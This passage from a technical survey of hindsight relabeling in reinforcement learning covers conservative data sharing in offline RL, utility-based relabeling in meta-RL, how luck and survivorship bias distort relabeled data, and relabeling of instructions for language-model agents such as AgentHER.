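gain of τ for ψ = return on ψ after training with τ − return on ψ after training without τ

The gain depends on the learner as well as on the trajectory. If the buffer already holds a thousand good runs north, another one will change little, however high its return, but a clumsy run may help a lot if it is the only recording of what happens near a wall. Computing the gain directly would mean training twice for every trajectory and task, so practical methods need a substitute that takes less compute, and the return is the obvious choice.

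When an agent is told its task and can keep collecting experience, a trajectory's return on a task seems to be a decent guide to how much it helps the agent learn that task, because relabeling with inferred tasks usually worked better than relabeling with random ones in the 2020 experiments. The return is a less reliable guide when the agent has to learn from a fixed dataset or work out which task it faces.

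### Why extra data can hurt an offline learner

Offline RL trains a policy on recorded data without further interaction. Its main difficulty is distribution shift, the gap between the actions the policy chooses and the actions in the data. Q-learning uses the value of the best next action, and if the data don't contain that action, the network's estimate of its value may be wrong. Taking the maximum favors estimates that are too high. An online agent would try the action and correct the estimate, but an offline agent can't, so the error persists and further updates carry it back to earlier states.

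Offline algorithms therefore usually keep the policy close to the recorded behavior. In simplified form, they look for the policy π that maximizes

J(π) − α D(π, π_β)

where J(π) is the return that π would earn according to the data, and π_β, the behavior policy, is how often the data contain each action in each state. D measures how far π departs from π_β, and α sets the weight of this penalty.

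Adding relabeled data changes π_β, and this can do harm even if every reward is correct. Suppose the expert data for a jumping task contain ten visits to some state, all with action 1. Relabeled data from running tasks add 90 visits with action 2, which is worth 1 less for jumping. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), a common offline algorithm, uses the penalty

D = Σₐ π(a | s) × (π(a | s) / π_β(a | s) − 1)

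With α = 0.1 and perfect value estimates, the best policy under this objective takes action 1 only 55 percent of the time. Before the addition, it always took action 1 because the data contained no other action.

*Conservative Data Sharing for Multi-Task Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) reports the same effect in a simulated two-legged walker that had to run forward, run backward and jump. The data included 5,000 steps of expert jumping and about 141,000 steps of less skilled running. A policy trained on the jumping data alone earned a return of 1,575. Adding all the running data, relabeled for jumping, lowered the return to 885. The KL divergence between the policy trained on jumping alone and the behavior in the data rose from 3.1 to 27.5.

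But sharing everything sometimes helps. When the data for all three tasks came from mediocre policies, it raised the average return from 285 to 748, even though the divergence rose there too. Sharing can help because more data reduces the error that comes from small samples, and because another task's data may be better than the task's own. Across three mixes of datasets, sharing everything beat sharing nothing on five of nine tasks. So training every task on every trajectory, which looked like a good default for an agent that can keep practicing, can either help or hurt when the dataset is fixed.

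### Conservative Data Sharing

Yu and colleagues propose a rule called Conservative Data Sharing (CDS). It gives a recorded step (s, a, s′) to task ψ, with the reward recomputed, if

Q̂(s, a, ψ) ≥ a chosen percentile of Q̂ among the steps collected for ψ

Q̂ is a conservative Q-value, the usual estimate of future return minus a penalty for actions that are more common under the policy than in the data. CQL already learns these values.

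HIPI compares tasks for a given step, while CDS compares steps for a given task. Suppose a step has a conservative value of 40 on jumping and 30 on running backward. If the thresholds are 80 and 20 respectively, CDS gives the step only to running backward, even though its value is higher on jumping. HIPI's log Z makes a similar correction, but CDS sets its threshold from the data already collected for the task. Far fewer outside steps will therefore qualify for a task with expert data than for one with poor data. CDS can also give a step to several tasks or to none.

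In practice, CDS gives each step a weight between 0 and 1 that increases with its margin over the threshold. The weights look sensible in Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm opens and closes a door and a drawer. For the task of opening the door, steps from closing the door had an average weight of 0.46, compared with 0.10 for opening the drawer and 0.02 for closing it. A recording of the arm closing the door would score badly as an attempt to open it, but it still shows how to handle a door.

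Yu and colleagues first tried a stricter rule that shares a step only if doing so reduces distribution shift. This rule was too restrictive. Policies trained with it succeeded in 49 percent of attempts on Meta-World, compared with 59 percent for sharing everything and 70 percent for CDS.

They also adapted HIPI to the offline setting. The other test domains were AntMaze, in which a four-legged robot must reach goals in a maze, and a simulated arm that uses camera images to lift and place objects.

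| Domain | CDS | HIPI-style labels | Share everything | Share nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, average return | 1,014 | 975 | 781 | 927 |
| Meta-World, success rate | 70% | 33% | 59% | 33% |
| AntMaze, success rate (mean of four settings) | 26% | 8% | 18% | 18% |
| Arm with camera, success rate | 75% | 71% | 66% | 61% |

CDS had the best average of the four in every domain, but it wasn't best on every task. On jumping, it scored 1,418, below both the HIPI-style rule (1,604) and no sharing (1,575). Most of its lead in the walker domain came from the running-forward task.

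The comparison is somewhat unfair to HIPI. Yu and colleagues describe their version as assigning each step to the task with the highest Q-value. If they left out log Z, they tested the rule that Eysenbach and colleagues had warned against. The omission would matter for the walker because its jumping reward multiplies height by ten, which puts values for different tasks on different scales. It would matter less on Meta-World, where every task has a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. There the larger problem is probably that the HIPI-style rule assigns each step to only one task, even though a step that involves the door could help with both opening and closing it.

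The AntMaze experiments also include a more direct test of whether performance is a good basis for labels. Yu and colleagues divided the same kind of maze recordings among the goals in two ways, either at random or by assigning each trajectory to the goal nearest to where it ended, much as HER would. The results were mixed, even though the second division gives each goal the trajectories that came closest to it. In the large maze, it raised the success rate of an agent trained without sharing from 13 to 19 percent. In the medium maze, it lowered the success rate from 22 to 17 percent without sharing, and from 37 to 18 percent with CDS. The first drop is within the margin of error, but the second is hard to dismiss. Yu and colleagues take the result as a sign that CDS works well with badly sorted data, and they don't explain why sorting the data lowered the success rate. Perhaps the sorted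 data for each goal covered less of the maze, and the missing paths would have helped more than a good ending did.

CDS also helped with BRAC, an offline algorithm that penalizes departures from the data explicitly. Averaging the four Meta-World tasks gives success rates of about 51 percent with CDS, 40 percent without sharing and 36 percent with everything shared. (The averages printed in the paper don't match its results for the single tasks.)

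The rule still doesn't measure how much the agent gains from the data. The thousandth copy of a good step would pass the threshold, but the agent would learn almost nothing from it. The rule does exclude data that are likely to make the policy worse, and this seems to be most of what an offline learner needs. It requires a reward function that can score any step on any task, and it requires all tasks to share the same dynamics.

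### Setting unknown rewards to zero

Often nobody has such a reward function. A person may have graded only a few recordings of a robot by hand. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) tested a crude remedy in *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They gave every ungraded step the lowest possible reward, zero, and trained as usual. They call this unlabeled data sharing (UDS), and it mislabels any step that deserved a reward.

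Recording a reward of zero for ungraded steps does no harm if the graded steps are a random sample. If a person grades a random tenth of the steps, the average recorded reward for any action in any state is about a tenth of the true average, and dividing every reward by ten doesn't change which behavior is best. Including the ungraded steps also gives ten times as much data about the dynamics. The bias appears when the graded and ungraded data differ. If the graded data cover only one route to a goal and the ungraded data cover a better one, the better route will appear to earn no reward.

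The paper's bound on the learned policy's return includes one loss from this bias and another from having too few samples. The loss from bias grows in proportion to the length of the task, while the loss from too few samples grows with the square of the length, so a large ungraded dataset should help most on long tasks. Assigning zero reward to ungraded behavior also does little damage if that behavior is poor, because its true rewards are low.

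Yu and colleagues tested these predictions on a simulated one-legged hopper, using 10,000 graded steps and about a million ungraded ones. The table gives scores from a standard benchmark for four of the seven combinations they tried.

| Graded data | Ungraded data | Graded data only | Zeros | Zeros with CDS weights | True rewards for everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Mediocre | 77 | 65 | 78 | 65 |
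| Mediocre | Random | 29 | 10 | 33 | 39 |
| Mediocre | Expert | 29 | 107 | 109 | 108 |
| Random | Expert | 10 | 96 | 101 | 103 |

In the first row, adding the ungraded data lowers the score just as much with the true rewards as with zeros, so the zeros aren't the cause. In the second row, adding the data with true rewards raises the score, while adding it with zeros lowers the score to about a third, so there the zeros are the cause. CDS weights fix the drop in both rows.

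On Meta-World, giving data from other tasks zero reward and weighting it with CDS led to a 71 percent success rate, about the same as CDS with the true rewards. The tasks give reward only for success, and a robot arm working on a drawer will seldom open a door, so most of the zeros must have been correct.

A more obvious remedy is to train a model on the steps that have rewards and use it to predict the missing ones. On Meta-World, policies trained this way succeeded 41 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent when the missing rewards were set to zero. Yu and colleagues suggest that the policy learns to choose steps whose reward the model overestimates, whereas a reward of zero is never an overestimate. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data Sharing through Kernel Function Approximation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) nevertheless uses estimated rewards in its theoretical analysis of the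 problem.

The strangest result is in the bottom row of the hopper table. All the good behavior in the dataset has a reward of zero, and only the random behavior has any reward, yet the agent learns to hop nearly as well as with the true rewards. It can't have learned from the rewards which behavior was better. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) offers an explanation. It finds that offline RL produces good policies on many benchmark datasets even if every reward is zero or has the wrong sign. Conservative algorithms penalize leaving the recorded behavior, so the agent has a reason to act in ways that keep it within the data for a long time. If most of the recorded behavior is competent, staying close to it is enough to produce a good policy.

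The paper argues that researchers should allow for this effect when they interpret offline benchmarks. The effect is also a reason for caution about the comparisons of relabeling rules above. A high score doesn't prove that a rule assigned the right tasks, because the agent might have scored well with the wrong ones. Failures are more informative, because if expert jumping data give worse results after someone adds running data, the added data must have caused the drop.

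### When the agent has to identify its task

In meta-RL, the agent has to infer its task from the rewards, so a trajectory is useful to the extent that it reveals the task. Even an unsuccessful trajectory can do this.

Wan and colleagues therefore replace the return in the HIPI posterior with a utility. In Hindsight Foresight Relabeling (HFR), the utility of a trajectory is

U_ψ(τ) = expected return on ψ of the policy that results from adapting to τ

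and the probability of relabeling τ with ψ is

q(ψ | τ) ∝ p(ψ) exp(U_ψ(τ) − log Z(ψ))

where Z(ψ) now normalizes utilities instead of returns. This is closer to the gain defined at the start of this section, since it asks how well the agent will do after using the trajectory. It measures only what the agent gets from adapting to the trajectory, however, and not how training on it will change the networks.

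Running the adapted policy for every trajectory and task would be slow, so HFR estimates the utility with networks that the agent already has. Wan and colleagues build on PEARL, a meta-RL algorithm based on SAC. PEARL has an encoder, a network that turns a set of recent steps and their rewards into an embedding, which is a short list of numbers representing what the agent has inferred about its task. The policy and the Q-function take the embedding as an input. For each training task, HFR does the following:

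1. It recomputes the rewards in τ under that task.
2. It passes the relabeled steps through the encoder to get an embedding.
3. It takes a batch of starting states and lets the policy choose an action in each, given the embedding.
4. It averages the Q-values of those actions to get the utility.

The method subtracts an estimate of log Z, then draws one task and adds the trajectory to that task's replay buffer. The main experiments use 50 to 150 training tasks, so this takes some computation for each trajectory, but it requires no further interaction with the environment.

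### The Four-Corners example

Return and utility differ most clearly in the square with four goals and four penalty zones, which Wan and colleagues call Four-Corners. A point starts in the middle and receives a reward of −1 for each step, or −3 inside the task's penalty zone, until it reaches the goal.

The trajectory that hovered in the penalty zone of one task, here called blue, lasted 20 steps. Its return of −58 on blue corresponds to 19 steps inside the zone and one outside.

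| Task | Return of the trajectory | Utility of the trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| Purple | −20 | −1,015 |
| Blue | −58 | −756 |
| Orange | −20 | −935 |
| Green | −20 | −931 |

If the trajectory is labeled blue, the agent sees the penalties and knows which corner to go to. If the trajectory is labeled purple, the agent sees 20 ordinary steps and can rule out blue, which leaves three corners. An agent that went straight to one of them would be right a third of the time.

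The four tasks are mirror images of each other, so log Z should be about the same for all of them. HIPI's posterior would then make each of the other labels e³⁸ times as likely as blue. HFR assigns the blue label, which has by far the highest utility. Wan and colleagues report that the agent's success rate in this environment was higher with HFR.

The utilities are rough. No episode here can return less than −60, so a value of −756 can't be a literal prediction of the return. Wan and colleagues call the numbers unnormalized, and only the differences between them matter. Those differences also vary a lot. The paper gives three more trajectories, one for each of the remaining zones, and HFR ranks the informative label first every time. The best label leads the next by 443 for a trajectory with five steps in its zone, but by only 11 for another with four. The second trajectory can't be that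 much less informative than the first, so the difference between the leads probably reflects errors in the Q-function.

### How much does utility help elsewhere?

In the five sparse environments where HFR beat HIPI and random relabeling, the agent had to reach a goal, push a block to a target or match a speed. Four-Corners isn't typical of these environments. When the only reward is for reaching the goal, the trajectories that reveal the task are mostly the successful ones, so the same label should often have both the highest return and the highest utility.

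Part of HFR's lead over the HIPI baseline may come from relabeling whole trajectories rather than from how it chooses tasks. HIPI relabels single steps according to their Q-values. A version of HIPI that also relabeled whole trajectories would have separated the two effects.

Wan and colleagues tested whether HFR's labels make tasks easier to identify. They trained a classifier on trajectories with their original labels to guess the task from the encoder's embedding of a trajectory. In Four-Corners, it was right for 77 percent of new trajectories with their original labels and for 90 percent of those that HFR had relabeled. In a sparse version of the speed task, the figures were 58 and 74 percent. These results support the method, but the test is partly circular because HFR used the same encoder to choose the labels.

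They also tried measuring how informative a trajectory is by the error of the Q-function when it is given the trajectory's embedding. A small error suggests that the embedding has captured the task. This measure worked less well overall than predicting the return after adaptation, which the agent is trying to maximize.

Another result suggests that relabeling can help even when dynamics differ between tasks, although the first section gave shared dynamics as a condition. In two environments, Wan and colleagues varied both the dynamics and the rewards between tasks without changing any of the methods, so a relabeled trajectory showed the wrong physics for its new task. Relabeling still helped somewhat, and HFR still did best. The wrong physics may matter less if a trajectory is mainly useful for showing which rewards go with which task.

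### Hindsight Task Relabeling

*Hindsight Task Relabelling* (Packer, Abbeel and Gonzalez, 2021) applies HER's rule to meta-RL without estimating any utility. Its method, Hindsight Task Relabeling (HTR), turns a state that the agent reached into the goal of a new task. This works because the paper considers only goal-reaching tasks with sparse rewards, where reaching the goal both completes the task and reveals which task it is.

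HER can give every step in a batch a different goal, but PEARL's encoder has to infer one task from the whole batch, which it can't do if the steps come from many tasks. Using one goal for a batch drawn from several trajectories doesn't work well either, because most of the trajectories never went near that goal. HTR therefore draws all the steps from a single trajectory and relabels them with one goal from that trajectory. Packer and colleagues also tried pooling trajectories that had reached similar places, but this was more complicated and worked no better.

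The HTR experiments used a moving point, a wheeled robot and a four-legged robot. The goal lay somewhere on a semicircle, and the agent got a reward only when it was close to the goal. PEARL without HTR learned nothing useful from this sparse reward. Earlier work had avoided the problem by training with a graded reward based on distance to the goal. With HTR, the agent learned from the sparse reward alone and did about as well on new goals as an agent trained with the graded reward.

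HTR worked best when it relabeled only 10 or 30 percent of batches, far less than the roughly 80 percent that suits HER. Packer and colleagues explain that HER's agent knows its goal, so it can learn the best route to each goal separately, and extra goals don't change what it should do for the original ones. HTR's agent has to search for its goal, and where it should look first depends on where goals usually are. Early in training, most relabeled goals are close to the start because the agent hasn't gone far. If these make up much of the data, the agent learns to search near the start.

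Their measurements on the moving point fit this account. The true goals were at a distance of 2. When HTR relabeled 50 or 80 percent of batches, the relabeled goals settled at an average distance of about 0.5. At 10 and 30 percent, they moved much closer to the true distance. The relabeled trajectories were all successes, but training on too many of them led the agent to look in the wrong place. Packer and colleagues suggest reducing the share of relabeled data to zero during training, or relabeling only data from tasks on which the agent has never earned a reward.

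## Can luck make a trajectory look optimal?

A trajectory can earn a high return through good behavior or good luck. Luck plays no part when the dynamics are deterministic, because the same action in the same state always leads to the same next state. When the dynamics are random, a poor choice sometimes turns out well, and a relabeling method that uses only the outcome will store that choice as an example of how to succeed.

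### A lottery

Suppose an episode consists of a single choice between a safe action and a gamble. The safe action always gives a reward of 3. The gamble gives 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, so its average reward is 1. To maximize average return, an agent should never gamble.

The maximum-entropy model behind HIPI weights each trajectory by the probability of its outcome times the exponential of its return.

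| Trajectory | Return | Weight | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play safe | 3 | e³ ≈ 20 | 0.9% |
| Gamble and win | 10 | 0.1 × e¹⁰ ≈ 2,203 | 99.1% |
| Gamble and lose | 0 | 0.9 × e⁰ = 0.9 | 0.04% |

The model therefore puts 99 percent of the probability on gambling. It also assigns the gambler a more than 99.9 percent chance of winning, although the real chance is one in ten. No policy can produce trajectories with this win rate, because a policy chooses whether to gamble but does not control whether the gamble wins.

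If a maximum-entropy policy can't change the odds, it weights each action by the exponential of its average return. This gives e³ ≈ 20.1 for the safe action and e¹ ≈ 2.7 for the gamble, so the policy chooses the safe action 88 percent of the time. It gambles the other 12 percent of the time only because of the bonus for randomness.

Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, a tutorial on this family of models, explains where the two answers part. Conditioning on a good trajectory changes the probabilities of the outcomes as well as those of the actions, as if the agent could influence its own luck at some cost. The value of an action then becomes

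Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + log(average of exp V(s′))

whereas an agent with no influence over the dynamics should use

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + average of V(s′)

Both averages are over the possible next states s′. For the gamble, the first formula gives 7.7 and the second gives 1. An unlikely but very good outcome can dominate the first formula, and Levine warns that this leads to risk-seeking behavior. He avoids this by fixing the dynamics at their true probabilities and optimizing only the policy, which yields the second formula. The RL half of HIPI's derivation already does this.

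The labeling half still contains log Z, which the lottery inflates. Adding up the weights in the table gives log Z ≈ 7.7, but the highest return any policy can achieve, including the randomness bonus, is log(20.1 + 2.7) ≈ 3.1. If the lottery always paid exactly 1, both numbers would be 3.1. Levine derives that, in general, log Z is an upper bound on the achievable value. The equality that Eysenbach and colleagues state is therefore not exact here, and relabeling subtracts the inflated log Z from every return.

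### How luck changes the labels

Suppose a batch contains 20 trajectories from an agent that chose at random. It played safe in ten, gambled and won in one, and gambled and lost in nine. The candidate tasks are the lottery and a task that pays the same amount whatever the agent does. HIPI-BC would assign the winning gamble to the lottery with probability 0.95, each safe trajectory with probability 0.02, and each losing gamble with probability 0.001. A policy cloned from the trajectories assigned to the lottery would gamble 84 percent of the time and earn 1.3 on average, compared with 2 for the random agent.

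These labels would be right if the demonstrator could change the odds. If it can't, only its action is evidence of its goal. Bayes' rule then assigns a gamble to the lottery with probability 0.19, whether it won or lost, and a safe trajectory with probability 0.64. Cloning with the labels from Bayes' rule produces a policy that gambles 23 percent of the time and earns 2.5.

HIPI-RL would assign the same labels in this example if its Q-function were accurate, because Q̃(s, a, ψ) averages over everything that might follow the action. Generalized Hindsight is more vulnerable to luck, because both AIR and Advantage relabeling start from the return that the trajectory actually earned. A winning gamble earns at least as much as any stored trajectory on the lottery, and its advantage is 7 if the current policy always plays safe. Subtracting the value estimate corrects for how easy the task is, but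 not for luck.

The effect of luck also depends on the size of the rewards. If all the payoffs were a tenth as large, the maximum-entropy model would gamble 46 percent of the time, and the policy with fixed odds would gamble 45 percent. Luck would then hardly distort the model, but both policies would choose almost at random.

### Cloning copies the lucky action

Methods that don't use exponential weights can have the same problem. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) studies methods that clone actions conditioned on a result, such as Decision Transformer, which predicts the next action from the history so far and a desired return. In one of its test environments, the agent chooses among three actions. One always gives a reward of 1. Another gives 1 half of the time but loses enough otherwise to average −2.5. If a random agent collected the data, a third of the trajectories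 with a return of 1 came from this gamble. A policy conditioned on a return of 1 will therefore take the gamble a third of the time and average −0.17. More data only makes the policy match that proportion more closely.

They also prove that, with unlimited data, a policy conditioned on some property of a trajectory will reliably reproduce that property if and only if knowing it doesn't change the probabilities of the environment's transitions. In the lottery, knowing that the return was 10 raises the probability of a win from 0.1 to 1, so a policy conditioned on a return of 10 won't reliably achieve it. Knowing that the agent gambled leaves the probability at 0.1, so a policy can reliably reproduce gambling. Knowing a trajectory's final state often changes the transition probabilities too, so HER's labels have the same weakness when they are used for cloning.

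Their correction, ESPER, replaces each trajectory's return with an average over similar behavior:

1. A network sorts the trajectories into clusters. It is trained so that the cluster helps to predict the agent's actions but doesn't help to predict the next state.
2. A second network estimates the average return in each cluster.
3. The policy clones the recorded actions, conditioned on this average instead of the return that the trajectory happened to earn.

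In the lottery, the clusters would be "played safe", with an average of 3, and "gambled", with an average of 1. Asking for 3 would produce a policy that always plays safe. In the three-action environment, ESPER earned the maximum of 1.0 and Decision Transformer earned −0.02. In a simplified version of the number puzzle 2048, ESPER won 81 percent of games and Decision Transformer won 57 percent. Decision Transformer did no better with 5 million recorded steps than with 5 percent of them. The paper also reports a large gain in Connect Four, but Decision Transformer's best average return is 0.2 in the text and 0.8 in the table. ESPER needs a fairly good model of the dynamics, and its adversarial training can be sensitive to settings. Paster and colleagues tested it only with returns, and an average makes less sense for other labels, such as an image of the desired result.

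Russo's guarantee that imitating successes can't lower the success rate also holds in random environments. Russo notes that a policy trained this way "cannot re-create the luck", but lucky successes do no harm as long as success is what the agent is meant to maximize, because actions that succeed more often supply more of the examples. Luck becomes a problem when someone converts a graded return into a yes-or-no success. Here is how three definitions of success would affect an agent that starts out choosing at random in the lottery and earning 2.

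| A trajectory counts as a success | Gambles after cloning | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| With probability equal to its return divided by 10 | 25% | 2.5 |
| If its return is above 2 | 9% | 2.8 |
| If its return is above 5 | 100% | 1.0 |

Russo shows that the definition in the top row preserves the original objective, so his guarantee applies to it. A moderate threshold can do better, as it does here, because it separates the actions more sharply, but a high threshold selects for volatile actions. He finds the same pattern in a simulation with 100 actions, where one reliably gives a reward of about 0.9 and the others average 0.5 but often land near 0 or 1. Raising the threshold helps up to a point, after which the volatile actions account for most of the successes and the new policy is worse than the old one. HIPI's exponential weights act much like a high threshold when the rewards are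 large.

The 2022 correction to cloning by Eysenbach and colleagues addresses the loss from averaging over tasks. Random dynamics make this loss more likely, but it can occur without luck. One of their examples does involve luck, with two actions that solve a task with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.4. Repeated relabeling and cloning failed to find the best policy, while the corrected method did. Each corrected update multiplies the odds of the better action by 0.4 / 0.3, so a policy that starts at even odds would choose it about 95 percent of the time after ten updates. But the correction works here only because success is the true objective. If "a return of 10" were the task in the lottery, the same correction would produce a policy that always gambles.

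Learning from failures might also make cloning less likely to imitate lucky gambles. *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) points out that relabeling for cloning uses every trajectory as a positive example of something and discards the evidence that its actions failed at the commanded goal. The paper's method also trains on that evidence. It isn't designed to correct for luck, but nine losing gambles would be useful evidence against gambling if the policy could learn from them.

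### When off-policy learning can correct for luck

Off-policy learning is less likely to be misled by luck, because it estimates the average return that follows an action. Given a representative sample of gambles, its estimate for the gamble approaches 1, and the agent learns to choose the safe action. Paster and colleagues also ran CQL, the offline algorithm from the previous section, on their three-action environment. It earned the maximum of 1.0 from the same data that misled Decision Transformer.

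But relabeling can bias the sample. Suppose agents pursuing various tasks have gambled 1,000 times and won 100 times. In 100 of these episodes, ten of which were wins, the lottery was the commanded task. If a relabeling rule assigns the other 90 wins to the lottery task but none of the other losses, the lottery task's data will contain 100 wins and 90 losses. The estimated value of gambling rises to 5.3, which is more than the safe action's reward, so the off-policy learner will gamble too. Keeping the original copies, as Generalized Hindsight does, reduces this bias but doesn't remove it.

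Luck can make a trajectory look optimal when the label depends on what happened after the action, as it does in HER and Generalized Hindsight. HIPI-RL chooses a task from the state and action alone, so winning and losing gambles are equally likely to be labeled with the lottery task. Random relabeling doesn't use the outcome either, and LEO uses every step for every goal. These three methods don't change the odds of winning in the relabeled data, although an inaccurate Q-function can still cause HIPI-RL to choose poor labels.

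### Survivorship bias in hindsight replay

The bias in HER has received the most attention. Schramm, Granados and colleagues call it a survivorship bias in *USHER* (2022). In one of their environments, a robot can take a short path to its goal through an area that stops it 75 percent of the time. HER picks a substitute goal beyond this area only if the robot got through, so the crossing appears safe under those goals.

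Their formula for the bias, leaving out the commanded goal and the number of steps remaining, is

P(s′ | s, a, g) = P(s′ | s, a) × P(g | s′) / P(g | s, a)

where P(g | s′) and P(g | s, a) are the probabilities that HER will choose g as the substitute goal, given the next state or given only the current state and action. Getting through the area makes a goal on the far side four times as likely as it was before the attempt. The apparent probability of getting through is therefore 0.25 × 4 = 1. When the dynamics are deterministic, the action already determines the next state, so the ratio is 1 and HER is unbiased.

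The commanded goals in the buffer may not fix this. If goals are points in a continuous space, a substitute goal almost never coincides exactly with a commanded one. Schramm and colleagues prove that the correct value for the commanded goal is then unbiased in a version of HER that tracks both goals. But a neural network generalizes between neighboring goals, so its overoptimistic estimates for substitute goals can affect its estimates for commanded ones.

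USHER corrects the bias by giving some steps more weight in training than others. It can't use hindsight goals alone, because no weight can restore failures that never appear. It therefore draws a fraction α of the substitute goals at random and weights each step by

W = P(g | s, a) / (α P(g | s, a) + (1 − α) P(g | s′))

With α = 0.5, half of the robot's crossings have the true survival rate of 25 percent and the other half have a rate of 100 percent, so the overall rate is 62.5 percent. The formula gives each survival a weight of 0.4 and each failure a weight of 2, which brings the weighted survival rate back to 25 percent.

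The probabilities in the formula have to be learned, and large weights make training unstable. Schramm and colleagues limited the weights and got the best performance with a range of about 0.77 to 1.3. In the example above, a range this narrow would leave the apparent survival rate near 50 percent, so the practical method gives up part of the correction to keep training stable.

It nevertheless changed what the agents learned:

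- A simulated car trained with HER ran a red light, while one trained with USHER waited.
- A point could jump to a random location and then stay frozen there for the rest of the episode. HER learned to do this every time, since in hindsight each jump had landed exactly on its goal. USHER learned to travel to the goal.
- A robot had to throw a ball that wind blew off course in half of the episodes. It succeeded 75 percent of the time with USHER and 55 percent with HER.
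- A wheeled robot faced a shortcut that was sometimes blocked. In simulation, it succeeded nearly every time with USHER and about half of the time with HER. On the physical robot, the scores were six and four out of ten, too few attempts to show much.

USHER matched HER on three deterministic tasks with a robot arm, so the correction does little harm to performance where it isn't needed, though it requires about 2.5 times as many network evaluations per update. The proof also assumes that the agent can observe everything that affects what happens next. The thrown-ball task violates this assumption because the wind is fixed at the start of each episode, yet USHER still did better there.

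### How much randomness is too much?

Most benchmarks barely test for this problem. Paster and colleagues note that the usual offline tasks, such as simulated walking and Atari games, are deterministic or nearly so, and that an agent can solve a deterministic task by replaying actions that worked once. *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024), a set of tests for agents that learn to reach goals from recorded data, includes random dynamics among its challenges. The 2020 experiments on general reward functions have only mild randomness, such as the noisy controls of Li and colleagues' robot arm.

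Slight randomness in the dynamics may do little harm. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that several methods of this kind, including cloning with relabeled goals, produce policies and values that change continuously as the dynamics move away from deterministic ones. The result doesn't cover HIPI's exponential weights, which can give even rare luck a large effect. If the lottery's gamble won only once in 1,000 attempts, it would be worth 0.01 on average, but the maximum-entropy model would still choose it 53 percent of the time.

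## What changes when the inferred task is a sentence?

Nearly all the methods so far need a formula that gives the reward of any recorded step under any task. Nobody can write such a formula for "find me a quiet hotel near the station". But a language model can read a trajectory and write an instruction that the trajectory fulfills. The task ψ is then a sentence, and the reward family is the set of all possible instructions. A model judges whether the trajectory fulfills the instruction, and this judgment replaces the reward formula.

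*The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced hindsight relabeling to language-model training. Its method, Hindsight Instruction Relabeling (HIR), treats the instruction as the goal and the model's answer as the trajectory. A simple script checks whether the answer is correct and changes the instruction to match. If the answer is wrong, the script in effect turns a request for a right answer into a request for a wrong one. The model then trains on all of the resulting instruction-answer pairs by supervised learning.

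On 12 reasoning tasks, a small language model trained with HIR averaged 68, compared with 56 when it trained only on its correct answers. Relabeling may not explain the whole difference, because HIR also rewards the model for varied answers. Without that bonus, its scores on two of the three tasks tested fell to 47 and 48, below the 67 and 87 it got by training only on correct answers.

### AgentHER: write a request, then verify it

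HIR's labels record only whether an answer was right. Ding (2026), in *AgentHER*, lets a language model write any request that fits. The trajectories come from language-model agents, which work through a task by taking actions such as clicking links or calling online services. AgentHER turns their failures into training data in four stages:

1. **Sort the failures.** A detector discards trajectories with nothing useful in them, such as crashes, and those with major errors, such as invented observations.
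2. **Summarize what the agent achieved.** A model lists the facts and results that the recorded observations support, whatever the original goal was.
3. **Write a request and verify it.** GPT-4o mini writes a new request that the trajectory fulfills. The request has to sound like something a real user would ask and match the original in complexity. A different model, Qwen2.5-72B, checks it against the trajectory. Each model gives a confidence between 0 and 1, and both must reach a threshold of 0.5. The first model gets up to three attempts.
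4. **Package the data.** The trajectory becomes an example of the new request for supervised fine-tuning, which is behavior cloning for language models. A further round of training makes the trajectory more probable under the new request than under the original one.

Ding tested AgentHER on WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites, and ToolBench, a set of tasks that require calling online services. GPT-3.5 Turbo produced 3,000 failures and 500 successes on WebArena, and 5,000 failures and 2,000 successes on ToolBench. The table gives success rates in percent on test tasks not in the training data.

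| Model | WebArena, successes only | WebArena, AgentHER | ToolBench, successes only | ToolBench, AgentHER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.3 | 29.9 | 67.8 | 75.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 29.9 | 37.7 | 75.4 | 83.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.8 | 26.5 | 61.2 | 72.6 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 16.4 | 24.8 | 58.3 | 69.0 |

The gains are large given that processing the 3,000 WebArena failures took 26 minutes and cost about three dollars. But the models were old by 2026, and the process may recover less from better agents. When Ding repeated it with failures from the improved 7B model, the share of failures that AgentHER could relabel fell from 71.5 to 66 percent over three rounds, and the third round added only 0.3 points.

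Some of the gain doesn't depend on matching the request to the trajectory. When trained with random requests, the 7B model still succeeded on 20.4 percent of WebArena tasks, 2.6 points more than when trained on successes alone. Perhaps a model can learn how to operate a website even from a mislabeled trajectory. With AgentHER's requests but no confidence threshold, the model succeeded on 22.3 percent of tasks.

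AgentHER rejected 28.5 percent of the WebArena failures and 24.5 percent of the ToolBench failures. Three annotators judged a sample of the accepted pairs and found 97.1 and 96.0 percent of them valid. With only one model as judge, the figures were 94.1 and 92.3 percent. The filter also discards usable data, since more than a third of the sampled rejected pairs were valid. In the published pseudocode, if no attempt passes both checks, AgentHER may keep a request that the first model gave a confidence between 0.4 and 0.5, even though the second model is never given requests in that range.

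One of the paper's examples suggests that two judges can miss a serious error. A user asked for open issues on a software project that nobody had updated in 30 days. The agent found 11 open issues, kept the eight with recent updates, and reported that none was out of date. The three it removed were the ones the user wanted, so it apparently filtered the wrong way. AgentHER changed the request to "list all open issues assigned to me", with their labels and dates. Both judges accepted the new request because the agent had retrieved all 11 issues, but its final answer covered only eight. A model trained on this pair would learn to drop issues from a complete list.

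### A true sentence can be a poor label

Even a correct verifier checks only that the trajectory fulfills the request. Inverse RL requires more, because it chooses a task with probability proportional to p(ψ) exp(R_ψ(τ) − log Z(ψ)). In AgentHER, the rule that a request must sound natural acts roughly like the prior p(ψ), and the verifier's judgment acts roughly like the return R_ψ(τ). But the verifier has no counterpart for the partition function Z(ψ), which is large for tasks where high returns are easy to get.

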